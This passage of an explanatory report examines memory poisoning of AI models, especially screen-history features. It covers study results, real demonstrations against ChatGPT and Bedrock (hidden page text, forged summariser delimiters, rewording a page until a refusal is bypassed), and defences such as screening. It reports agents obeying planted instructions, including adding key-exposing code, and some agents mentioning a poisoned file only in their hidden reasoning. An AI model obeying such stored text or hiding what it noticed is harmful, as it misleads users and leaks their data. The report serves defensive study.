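It didn't remove faint text on webpages, and may have made that text easier to capture. Text colour doesn't affect the accessibility tree, so the summariser can receive a nearly invisible sentence as clearly as a headline, and no longer has to read it from an image.

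The change may also let hidden descriptions and undrawn nodes enter the history. The image captions that Computer History collects from the browser may include the descriptions that website authors write for screen readers. If so, the feature already stores text that sighted users don't see. The tree can also contain parts of a page that the user never scrolled to. OpenAI may filter some of this out, but its public descriptions of the feature don't explain how it treats invisible elements. Anyone with the feature could test this by opening a page that contains a harmless hidden sentence and then searching the memory files for it.

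The move probably increased exposure a little for someone who mostly reads webpages, and probably reduced it for someone who spends the day looking at scanned documents and other people's shared screens. The products may also differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI required the macOS accessibility permission for Chronicle too. However, when OpenAI described what the summariser could process, it listed only frames, recognised text, timing and file paths.

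### Text that arrives without browsing

Malicious text can enter Chronicle's memories even if the user never visits a hostile page. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Chronicle and Screen-Context Memories* (2026) names phishing emails and a colleague's shared screen as other routes.

Text from an email may enter the history even if the user never opens it. An inbox usually shows the subject line and often the first few words, which is enough space for "our accounts office has moved". Notifications also show short pieces of text, and they can appear while the user is working in a different app. Text from an excluded app might still be recorded if Computer History treats the notification as part of the system rather than the app. OpenAI's descriptions also leave open whether it does.

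Private messages seem to enter the history. The entry MacStories printed listed a Messages conversation that was only briefly active, and the assistant later answered questions about it correctly. Kaspersky recommends excluding messaging apps used for private conversations to protect privacy, which would also keep strangers' messages out of memory.

Computer History has an advantage over Chronicle when someone shares a screen. Chronicle could have read a colleague's document from the pixels. According to Kaspersky, Computer History records only the meeting window's title unless live captions are on. But the organiser often chooses that title, and when captions are on, a participant could get a false statement into the record by saying it aloud. Users agree to pause Computer History during calls, mainly to avoid recording people without consent. Pausing would also keep such statements out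 of the record, but the MacStories reviewer doubts that many people will comply.

### Keeping only text that both channels contain

One countermeasure is to capture the screen both ways and keep only the text found in both. This would exclude a hidden node because it isn't in the screenshot. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest comparing the two to flag such content, but they haven't tested it.

Giving a model both the tree and screenshots is not enough to stop these attacks. With screenshots added to MobileRun's input, attack success with Gemma fell from 89% to 62% in the mode with a separate planning step but rose from 85% to 90% in the direct mode. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports no benefit on a calendar site, where attacks succeeded in 8.7% of trials with the tree alone and 10.5% with screenshots added, a difference well within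 chance. Software has to enforce the comparison between the two as a separate step, because a model given both can still act on text that appears in only one.

Such a step might raise few false alarms. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) describes an audit that hid each listed element in turn and checked whether the screenshot changed. Of 10,571 elements, 10 made no difference when hidden, and another 79, all low-contrast text, made only a faint one. However, the researchers checked their own lists of on-screen elements, on apps they had chosen. Real webpages are likely to be messier, and a screen history can't normally hide parts of other companies' apps to run the same test.

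Software could instead check the visibility flags and element sizes in the tree, which would take little computation. That works for apps that report these properties accurately, but a hostile app or page can misstate them because it supplies them itself.

Faint text is a harder problem because it is present in both channels. A vision model used to confirm that a sentence was in the screenshot would probably find the faint text, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' test did. The check would have to estimate whether a person could see the text, for instance by measuring its contrast and size. If the check were too strict, it would discard ordinary grey captions.

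The rule would also discard useful material. Scanned documents have no text in the tree, and an icon button's name doesn't appear in the screenshot, so a record of which button the user pressed could lose its meaning. Blind users read a page through its descriptions, so deleting those would remove what they read. OpenAI would also have to bring back screenshots, at least briefly, after promoting the feature as not using them.

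Even so, dropping nodes that never appeared on screen seems worth doing for sighted users, except for the names of controls they click. This would remove the one kind of text they have no chance of noticing. It would not remove the bookkeeper's original notice, which was in plain view and would be in both channels.

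## How often does a stored poison come back and change what the assistant does?

Tests published in 2026 found rates from 0% to 99%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, and the rest from how each memory system selects what to store and retrieve. None of the tests used a screen history. Either an agent read the poison while doing a task, for example in an email or a tool's output, or the researchers put it into memory themselves.

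AgentPoison (2024) showed that a poisoned memory could take over an agent's actions, and MINJA (2025) planted malicious plans by prompting the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticises both for requiring direct access to the memory store or to the agent itself. Most of the newer tests assume an attacker who can only put text where an agent will read it.

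### One poisoned result, many later tasks

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo, the source of the invoice example above, to track a single piece of poison through a long series of ordinary tasks. Each of the benchmark's 155 trajectories consists of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking or the messaging app Slack. The agent does the tasks in order and starts each one in a fresh session, so only its memory carries over. The researchers add one hostile passage to one tool's output during the first task and don't insert it again. The attacker's goals are easy to verify, such as transferring $10 to a particular account or praising a particular hotel.

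They ran the same agent with five open-source memory systems and measured three rates. The storage rate is the share of trajectories in which some recognisable part of the poison reaches memory, even if the system has reworded it. The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks for which the system brings it back. The later-effect rate is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The last two are related as follows:

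later-effect rate = retrieval rate × effect rate given retrieval

For the memory system A-MEM, the calculation is 89.84% × 23.39% ≈ 21.0%. The same multiplication gives the reported figure for the other four systems, as expected if agents show this unusual behavior only after retrieving the poison.

The table shows the results for the 93 trajectories that stay within one area of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model.

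| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

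How often a system stores the poison is a poor guide to how often the poison does harm. Four of the systems stored it almost every time, but the share of later tasks affected ranged from about 8% to 21%. Even when the poison was in the agent's input, it changed the agent's behavior at most a quarter of the time.

The last two columns can also give quite different impressions of the risk. If each later task carried an independent 15.3% chance of going wrong, about 65% of Letta's trajectories would include at least one affected task, given their length, but only 16.67% did. With Letta, the poison usually either affected no later tasks in a trajectory or affected many of them. The earlier 93% figure for the bookkeeper assumed independence, so it probably overstates her chance of misdirecting at least one invoice during the year, but if one is misdirected, the others probably will be too.

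These figures are for poison that nobody had adapted to the memory system. When Yang and colleagues had another model revise the poison for each system, the later-effect rate rose in all five. It roughly doubled for A-MEM, to 44.01%, and tripled for Letta, to 46.26%. With Mem0 and Graphiti, the revised poison was also less likely to succeed in the session where the agent first read it, so someone who checked the agent's behaviour only right after it read a hostile page would have underestimated the danger. For Mem0, immediate success fell from 20.97% to 9.68% while the later-effect rate rose from 7.90% to 21.02%.

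### Why the memory systems differ

A-MEM saves a note of each session, which can keep much of the original text, and searches those notes directly. Memora extracts short facts but links each one to the episode it came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also retrieve the poisoned episode. These designs help explain why both systems retrieved the poison in more than 85% of later tasks.

Graphiti also stores whole episodes, but its search returns only short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held the poison word for word, but the search results left it out. Mem0 loses more of the poison during storage, because a model picks out facts from each session and discards the rest. But Mem0 seems to retrieve the poison it does store nearly every time. Dividing its retrieval rate by its storage rate gives about 93%. This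 is only a rough estimate, because one rate counts tasks and the other counts trajectories.

Letta has a core memory that is always in context, like the one in MIRIX. Poison that gets into it reaches every later task, whatever the task is about, which would explain the clustering described above. It would also explain why Letta's later-effect rate stayed at around 15% in trajectories of up to 60 tasks, while the rate in the other four systems declined with distance from the first task.

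These rates also depend on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini in place of Luna, Graphiti retrieved the revised poison in 38.08% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 0.28%. With Memora, the same change increased the rate of later effects from 29.76% to 48.66% of tasks.

Computer History doesn't exactly match any of the five. Its summariser selects material, as Mem0's does, but writes several hundred words every ten minutes, which is closer to A-MEM's notes. If a summary of those files also went into the developer's instructions, as in the early Codex code, that summary would behave like Letta's core memory, and a poisoned entry would do the most damage there.

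### How poison copies itself

In about 40% of the cases where A-MEM retrieved poison, the results included at least one entry that the system had written or rewritten after the first task. In 8% of cases, the results included only these copies and not the original. With the revised poison, the 40% figure rose to 63%. All five systems produced some copies.

As in the bookkeeper's case, the agent can create a copy of the poison by acting on it, because the memory system then records what the agent did. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of its records, but a screen history can't easily do that, so copying could be more common there.

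In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in ordinary project files. They planted hostile instructions in the files that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, consult for guidance. Each agent then did a task that gave it a chance to follow the instruction, an unrelated task, and another task like the first. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of model and instruction. One instruction told the agent to add code that would expose the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 60% of trials on the first task and in all trials on the third. The researchers attribute the increase to the model finding the code already in the project and becoming less suspicious.

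The attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5.2 when the instruction was to install an outdated package with known security flaws, but the model hadn't recognised it as an attack. In a case that Gadgil and colleagues describe, the model left the installation to the user and copied the instruction from a file that the agent might read into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads at the start of every session.

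A falling success rate can be misleading too. Haiku installed the package in 80% of the first tasks and 10% of the later ones, mostly because the package was already installed.

### What a crowded memory does to the poison

Most of these tests began with an empty or nearly empty memory, which is unrealistic for an assistant that someone has used for months. Yang and colleagues therefore took 31 trajectories that mix all four areas of work and ran them both with an empty memory and with a history of earlier use. To create that history, the agent replayed about 50 earlier conversations (roughly 500 messages) before it encountered the poison. They tested each trajectory with four attacker goals, for 124 runs per memory system.

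| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks: empty start | Retrieved in later tasks: after 50 conversations | Runs affected at least once: empty start | Runs affected at least once: after 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 60.48% | 45.16% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 37.90% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
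| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 25.00% | 12.90% |

The systems stored the poison about as often as before, so the difference arose after storage. A search returns a limited number of entries, such as five notes in A-MEM or 20 facts in Mem0, so each entry is less likely to be returned as the store grows. With A-MEM and Memora, the agent was about as likely as before to act on the poison once it had retrieved it, which suggests that the extra entries made the poison harder to find but no less effective.

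Letta changed the most, with no later task going wrong even though it still stored the poison in 95.97% of runs. Yang and colleagues think the existing material may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new information. That would fit the all-or-nothing pattern in the first table, since poison that doesn't reach the core memory isn't kept permanently in the model's input.

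Memora's result is the most worrying. The attack affected only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs had at least one affected task, and those runs averaged around 2.5. A single affected task is enough to transfer money or leak a confidential file.

A screen history fills up far faster than these memories did. At 48 entries a day, Computer History would pass 50 entries early on the second day and 1,000 in about a month of working days. A ten-minute summary isn't equivalent to a conversation, but the difference in scale is large. An old poisoned entry should therefore be less likely to come back for a randomly chosen request than it was in MemoryDojo.

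The bookkeeper, however, asks about one particular supplier, so the false notice competes mainly with other entries about that supplier, and thousands of entries about other things hardly matter. If she deals with the supplier once a month, there may be few genuine entries to rank above it. The replayed conversations in MemoryDojo covered general subjects such as documentary recommendations, so the test doesn't show how much protection accurate entries on the same subject would give. A page left open for half an hour could also end up in three summaries, giving the notice three chances to be retrieved.

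A crowded memory store is a poor safeguard against poison because it makes useful memories harder to retrieve too. Poison can add to that problem, and in A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 it left the agent worse at answering questions about the earlier conversations.

### When the later request matches the poison

*Hidden in Memory* directly tested the effect of a later request that matches the subject of a false memory. The researchers call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because a false memory about the user can sit unused until a relevant request arrives. They built 700 test cases from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code, and planted each false memory through a document that the user asked the assistant to process. They then started new sessions without the document, in which half of the requests concerned the same subject as the false memory.

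In tests with six models, the system retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. In tasks where the assistant could take actions, it acted on a retrieved memory 60% to 89% of the time if the request was related and 6% to 17% of the time if it wasn't. The researchers found that the memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement, because the model could use them and still appear to be helping.

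For related requests, the estimated success rate over the whole chain, from document to action, was between 41.0% and 73.9% for attacks meant to change how the assistant talked, and between 3.0% and 66.0% for those meant to change its actions. The 3.0% is consistent with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored only about 6% of the memories meant to cause actions. It still acted on 60% of such memories when they were retrieved for a related request, so most of its protection came from refusing to store them. A screen history that saves entries automatically could bypass that protection.

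Torres and colleagues also used matching requests in their test of GhostWriter, an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. One of their examples is nearly the bookkeeper's problem. An email says that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and it later sends a message there. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory agents and four models, with a memory that held one simulated working week. Without defences, the agents stored the poison about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. (The paper also presents a defence, AM-Sentry.)

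ExpeL was the least vulnerable agent, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores records of past attempts at tasks, and the researchers think the model relies on these less than on stated facts because it treats them as examples to learn from. This is encouraging for designs that keep a claim separate from a record of where it appeared. However, ExpeL was much more vulnerable than the other agents to an ordinary prompt injection.

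Torres and colleagues compared direct commands with milder versions that stated false facts or made polite requests. The milder versions worked much less often when the attack required the agent to exceed the user's limits, such as a rule against sending email without review. The drop was smaller when the aim was to corrupt the agent's output or leak information. The bookkeeper's false notice doesn't require the assistant to break any rule, so it belongs with the attacks that mild wording weakens only a little.

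These results seem to conflict with MemoryDojo, where the agent followed retrieved poison only 14% to 24% of the time. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of later tasks. MemoryDojo counts all later tasks, whereas GhostWriter's figure comes from requests selected to suit the poison. When Yang and colleagues separated tasks by area of work, A-MEM's agent followed retrieved poison in 27.26% of cases within the area the attacker targeted and 5.37% outside it. The attacker's goals also differ. Sending $10 to a stranger rarely helps with the user's request, but the assistant needs an email address to send an invoice.

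The MemoryDojo rates are therefore the better guide to how often poison affects everyday use. But when the bookkeeper asks for the supplier's invoice, the rates for matching requests are more relevant, and they are much higher.

### Noticing the poison without removing it

In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 often recognised hostile memories. It refused to add the key-exposing code in every trial, and it always ignored a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card. But after the sequences in which the researchers repeated the same attack, the planted text was still in the files 97% of the time. In one example, Opus told the user that the credit card rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it.

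Asking before editing someone's files is reasonable, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may use a weaker model. GPT-5.2 removed the instruction about the SSH key in all ten sequences and GPT-5.5 removed it in eight, so models can delete such instructions. However, they risk deleting something the user wanted.

No model was consistently safe. Opus installed the outdated package in nine of ten single-session trials. GPT-5.5 never exposed the key, but it recommended the planted credit card every time. The researchers suggest that brand promotion, like a false fact about a supplier, is harder to catch because it resembles a genuine preference.

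A coding agent may flag a poisoned memory file as an attack and still produce vulnerable code, as some agents did in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026). The study tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two open-weight models, on 36 programming tasks. The memory files either presented removing security checks as good practice or demanded it outright. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which is not part of the final message that the developer reads.

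### Memories that contain screenshots

The tests so far used text memories, but Recall keeps screenshots. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked web agents whose memories hold both text and images. These agents search memory with a screenshot of the current page. The researchers put the poison directly into memory and placed a visual mark on later webpages. When an agent reached a marked page, its search retrieved the poisoned entry.

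The researchers tested three agents, four models and four kinds of harm, for a total of 48 combinations. Retrieval exceeded 90% in all but one combination, and the success rate of the whole attack ranged from 22.52% to 99.15%. In one configuration, retrieval fell to zero when the researchers removed the part of the poison that matched the mark.

These success rates are the highest in this group, and they depend on the strongest assumptions. The attacker has to write to the memory and also control part of a page that the agent visits later. A recorder like Recall could make writing to the memory easier, because it saves an image of whatever the user views, but the attacker would still need to control part of the later page. The agents also completed only 12% to 47% of their ordinary tasks before any poisoning, so the rates may not carry over to more capable agents.

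### Is it hard to get poison stored?

The studies disagree most about storage. Gadgil and colleagues planted their instructions by hand because their early attempts to get the agents to write them from outside content did not readily succeed. Torres and colleagues report a storage rate of 98%. *Hidden in Memory* reports rates from 5.5% to 99.8%, depending on the model, the type of memory and the attacker's aim. Dash and colleagues tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found average success rates of 50.46% for the attacks and 41.05% for retrieval.

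The main reason is probably that different components decide what to save. The agents in the GhostWriter test save nearly everything they process, so the 98% reflects their design more than the attacker's skill. Claude Code and Codex would have had to edit files that they treat as instructions, and they seem to guard those more carefully. Dash and colleagues found that agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. The surrounding software also matters. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when run with a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which changed how it received documents and used its memory tool.

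The studies also differ in how much effort the attacker makes. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the hostile emails, an attack they call MemGhost. They counted an attack as successful only if a single email stored a false memory, the agent's reply didn't reveal this, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. On 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built on Claude Code's software with Sonnet 4.6. Gadgil and colleagues therefore probably had difficulty because they tried simple attacks on well-guarded files, rather than because memory poisoning is hard in general.

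For a screen history, the evidence is also weakest on storage. Like the GhostWriter agents, Computer History records automatically, without waiting for a model to decide what is worth remembering, but its summariser can still leave things out. Mem0 may be the closest comparison, since it also relies on a model to select what to keep. It stored some trace of the poison in 48% to 61% of runs when the poison had not been adapted to one area of work or the memory was crowded. However, Mem0 worked from the record of a single task. A ten-minute screen summary has to cover everything the user looked at, so it could more easily leave out one sentence on one page.

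The later steps should carry over better, because a search compares the request with the stored text, however that text arrived. If the summariser kept the bookkeeper's notice half the time, the retrieval and use rates from *Hidden in Memory* for related requests and actions would give a 28% to 42% chance that the assistant would use the false address when she asked it to send the invoice. The half is a guess, and competing entries about the same supplier could lower the result.

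## Has memory poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers have poisoned ChatGPT's memory, which shows that such an attack can work. Businesses have also tried to plant favourable memories in the assistants of people who click their links, though these attempts may not have worked. None of the reports of these cases identifies a user who was harmed.

### Demonstrations on real products

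Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, attacked ChatGPT's memory in May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced it. He put instructions in a Google document and referred to it in a conversation. ChatGPT saved each instruction as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. Uploading an image also worked. When he tried a webpage, ChatGPT read it but at first refused to save anything. Rehberger got past the refusal a few times by changing the request on the page. He concluded that the refusals came from the model and that no rule in the surrounding software prevented it from saving memories from webpages.

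ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved something, so an alert user could have noticed. A new entry in Computer History would not alert the user in this way, because the summariser writes one every ten minutes.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. In June he sent a more alarming version, the attack on the macOS app mentioned earlier. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that a webpage planted a memory telling ChatGPT to include an image in its replies. The image's address pointed to Rehberger's server and contained text from the conversation, so the app sent him that text whenever it fetched the image. This continued in every later conversation.

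OpenAI fixed one part of this in September 2024, when it updated the Mac app to stop it leaking conversations through images. Before then, it had a check that blocked images from suspicious addresses, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. Webpages and documents could still plant memories after the update, and Rehberger reported in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post on Embrace The Red, that this remained possible. The fix would not help the bookkeeper, because her assistant would send the invoice to the wrong address by ordinary email rather than through a hidden channel.

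*When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an attack that is closer to what could happen with a screen history, because it targeted the model that summarises the chatbot's sessions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the paper in October 2025. The researchers built a travel chatbot with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents, and turned on its memory. When a session ends, a model summarises it, and later sessions receive the summary as part of their system instructions. Amazon's default prompt instructs the summarising model never to forget any detail.

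In the demonstration, the user gave the chatbot a link to a page about national parks. The page contained hidden text, but the chatbot's answer looked normal. The hidden text imitated the markers that separated the conversation from the summariser's own instructions, and the summariser then copied the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented heading, "validation goal". When the user came back several days later to book a trip, the chatbot made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

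Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in Bedrock. Amazon told the researchers that its Guardrails filter effectively protects against such attacks, and the researchers accept that the built-in protections can stop this one. They ran the demonstration with Guardrails off, so it doesn't test Amazon's claim. They also built the chatbot themselves, and it had no real customers.

Tenable, another security company, attacked ChatGPT. When a user asks ChatGPT to open a page, a second model, SearchGPT, reads it without access to the user's memories, presumably so that a hostile page can't reach them. *HackedGPT* (2025) shows how the researchers got round this separation by leaving instructions in the comments under a blog post. SearchGPT included instructions for ChatGPT in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them and updated its memories. The researchers also got past OpenAI's check on web addresses,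 because it accepted any Bing link, including those that redirect to other sites.

This result counts against any design in which one model reads strangers' text and another acts on the first model's output, including a screen history with a separate summariser.

The current status of Tenable's findings is unclear. According to BeyondMachines, OpenAI has since improved the address check and added protection against links that submit a prompt automatically. In November 2025 several of the demonstrations still worked on ChatGPT 5, but Tenable shows the memory attack only on the older 4o model. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable's advisory on the memory flaw, still listed it as "unpatched" in early December 2026, but the last entry in the advisory's timeline is from March 2025, so that status isn't good evidence that the attack works today.

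An attacker may be able to poison memory without a model reading the hostile text. Paz (2025), in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, reported that a malicious page could use the visitor's ChatGPT login to send a forged request that wrote directly to memory. A filter on what the assistant reads would not catch text written this way.

### Attempts in the wild

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security products and others in health, finance and legal services. A typical prompt was an instruction to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

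The companies put these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and in links. Clicking one opens an assistant with the prompt already filled in. Unlike screen capture, this method requires the user to click. Text captured from a page also starts out as someone else's, but these prompts arrive as the user's own message, so software that records where each memory came from might well list the user as the source.

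Microsoft found the prompts by examining links in email traffic, so its count doesn't measure how common other routes are. Nor does it measure how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything. The researchers say only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot. Still, website owners can install freely available tools to make the buttons, so more than 31 companies have probably tried. Promotion is hard for models to detect, as the planted credit card rule showed.

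Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for hostile or unwanted instructions on the web in general. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 known phrases and then checked the matches, partly by hand. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, and another 3,312 through two search services for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

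That is about one affected page in every 124,000. Someone who opened 100 random pages a day would come across one roughly every three and a half years, though people don't browse at random and the most popular sites had lower rates. Most of the injected text was not aimed at an assistant's memory. The most common template told the model to return random numbers, and site owners used thousands of other injections to try to protect their content or detect bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data. The closest to memory poisoning was a template with 541 copies on a single site, which told models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and cite it in all discussions.

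Few of these injections would get into a screen history. The counts below come from the study, and the last column is an inference from how screenshots and accessibility capture work.

| Where the text was | Injections | Could a screen history record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a web response that browsers don't draw, such as headers and code comments | 10,779 | Rarely |
| In the page but hidden, for example by tiny or faint lettering | 2,703 | Sometimes, depending on the capture method |
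| Visible in the page | 236 | Yes |
| Gone when the researchers checked again | 1,583 | Unknown |
| On pages that couldn't be loaded | 86 | Unknown |

Even the first row has exceptions, since eight injections were in page titles. Browsers often show these in the window title, which Computer History would record. But people who write injections for web crawlers mostly put the text where a crawler will find it and a screen recorder won't. If screen histories became popular, attackers would have a reason to put text where a screen recorder would capture it.

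Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were summarising the pages, a task similar to the summary step of a screen history. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text, without the code that showed which parts were hidden, and it reached 8% for small models. Chronicle may use a small model to write its summaries. As in the accessibility study, a model that repeated the instruction in its summary without obeying it would have counted as safe.

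The crawl is worse at finding false facts. It searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a false notice that a supplier's accounts office has moved would contain no such phrase. The crawl would also miss pages behind a login and sites that show hostile text only to AI systems, like the site Tenable's researchers built for one of their demonstrations. The true number of injections is therefore higher, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much.

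Malicious injections may be increasing. Google also searched the same public archive of webpages, which leaves out most social media, and found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google did not publish the number of malicious cases, and most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks.

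### Has anyone been harmed?

The most vivid stories about memory poisoning are invented. Microsoft uses a fictitious supplier in its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a company because a poisoned assistant recommended it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a webpage leads an assistant to recommend a fake travel agency a month later, after the user's flight is cancelled. The scenario is useful for planning defences.

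David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using the technique widely and that most known examples come from researchers. This fits the rest of the evidence, but such harm would be hard to confirm. Someone who buys accounting software on an assistant's advice has little reason to suspect a button they clicked three weeks earlier, and the company that planted the recommendation won't tell them.

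### Why there is so little evidence about screen histories

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public end-to-end poisoning test of Chronicle or Computer History, and no reported incident involving either. The attack on Recall mentioned earlier targeted its stored database, so it doesn't count.

The nearest research covers only part of the process. *PerceptFence* (2026) deals with assistants that watch a shared screen, and its artificial test cases include instructions displayed there, but it doesn't test what a product later remembers. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tracks an instruction as it is saved to memory and affects a later task, in which the agent adds the attacker's account to a calendar event. However, the user gives the agent the hostile text, image or PDF directly. Kaspersky's review of Computer History covers privacy and data theft and includes no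 injection test.

Researchers found a serious flaw in the Mac app that runs Computer History. According to Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), malicious software already on the computer could take control of the app, read past conversations and have ChatGPT carry out commands. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September 2026, and there were no known victims. An attacker who controlled only a webpage could not have used the flaw.

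The lack of a published test is a little reassuring, because somebody might have reported a crude attack by now if one worked every time. Rehberger attacked ChatGPT's memory soon after that feature launched, and anyone with a Mac and the right subscription could try the same with Computer History.

But researchers have had only about four months with each product, and only paying Mac users could turn either one on, whereas ChatGPT's memory was on by default. Researchers also tend to give a company time to respond before they publish. Rehberger's data theft attack became public about three months after he reported it, and Tenable was still asking OpenAI for news 11 weeks after sending its full report. A flaw found in Computer History in the autumn of 2026 could easily still be unpublished.

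The lack of incidents is even weaker evidence. These products have few users, so attackers have little reason to write pages that target them. If an attack did succeed, the victim might not be able to tell. By the time the bookkeeper learned that an invoice had gone to the wrong address, the raw events would be gone, and the bookkeeper would probably blame a scam email or a careless assistant.

The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the launch of Computer History as a hazard rather than an incident. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* explains that harm is plausible but nobody has reported any. An AI system wrote that explanation from press coverage, so the label reflects what journalists had reported and isn't evidence that the OECD tested the feature.

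## Can hostile text be stopped before it is stored?

The bookkeeper's false notice does lasting damage only if it becomes a memory entry. Software can prevent that by leaving the page out of the recording, screening the captured text, or restricting what the assistant may remember.

### Leaving apps and sites out

Computer History lets users exclude apps and websites they name or, according to Kaspersky, create an allowlist of the only ones it may record. An exclusion list does little against poisoning because the user has to name the hostile site in advance. An allowlist is much stronger. If the bookkeeper allowed only her accounting software and her company's website, a notice on an unfamiliar page would not be recorded.

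But the assistant would then miss much of her work. Orders, queries and invoices arrive by email, so she would probably add her email program to the allowlist. Anyone who knows her address can put text there. An allowlist selects text by app or web address, and neither shows who wrote it. If she added a browser without restricting the websites, almost anyone's text could get in. Even a short list of reputable sites can include shared documents, search results and comments like the ones Tenable's researchers used. Her accounting software may display notes that suppliers typed on their invoices.

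Pausing the recording, like using an exclusion list, depends on the user recognising the danger in advance. OpenAI also advises pausing during sensitive work, and during communications unless the people involved have agreed to be recorded, but this protects secrets rather than the assistant's memory. The Next Web read similar advice for Chronicle as an admission that the feature would capture things it shouldn't.

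A more practical option is for the bookkeeper to open unfamiliar links in a private browsing window, which Computer History doesn't record. But she would have to distrust a link before seeing the page, and people mostly use private windows for things they want to hide. If she becomes suspicious soon afterwards, she can clear the last ten minutes, hour or day of history, according to IT Brief Australia.

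Built-in exclusions also focus on privacy. OpenAI's browser memories are a separate feature based on summaries of visited pages. OpenAI filters credentials, addresses, and medical and financial information out of these memories, and blocks summaries on some sensitive sites, such as adult sites. If "addresses" includes email addresses, the filter might catch the false notice by accident, but it would then also stop the assistant from remembering genuine notices.

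### Screening for instructions

Write-time screening means checking content for hostile material before storing it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a four-stage screen in Aegis, an open-source memory system that the author's company develops. The first stage checks length and format, the second looks for passwords, keys and personal data, and the third applies fixed rules for phrases typical of injections. In the fourth, a language model classifies the text, though in normal use Aegis calls the model only for some entries, such as those from untrusted sources.

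The table compares Aegis with other detectors. The direct injections were commands addressed to a model, and the indirect ones were instructions inside content that an agent's tools return. False alarms were measured on two sets of harmless text, one containing words that often appear in attacks and the other ordinary.

| Screen | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | False alarms, suspicious words | False alarms, ordinary text |
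|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple phrase matching | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2, a trained detector | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis, all four stages, with Haiku | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

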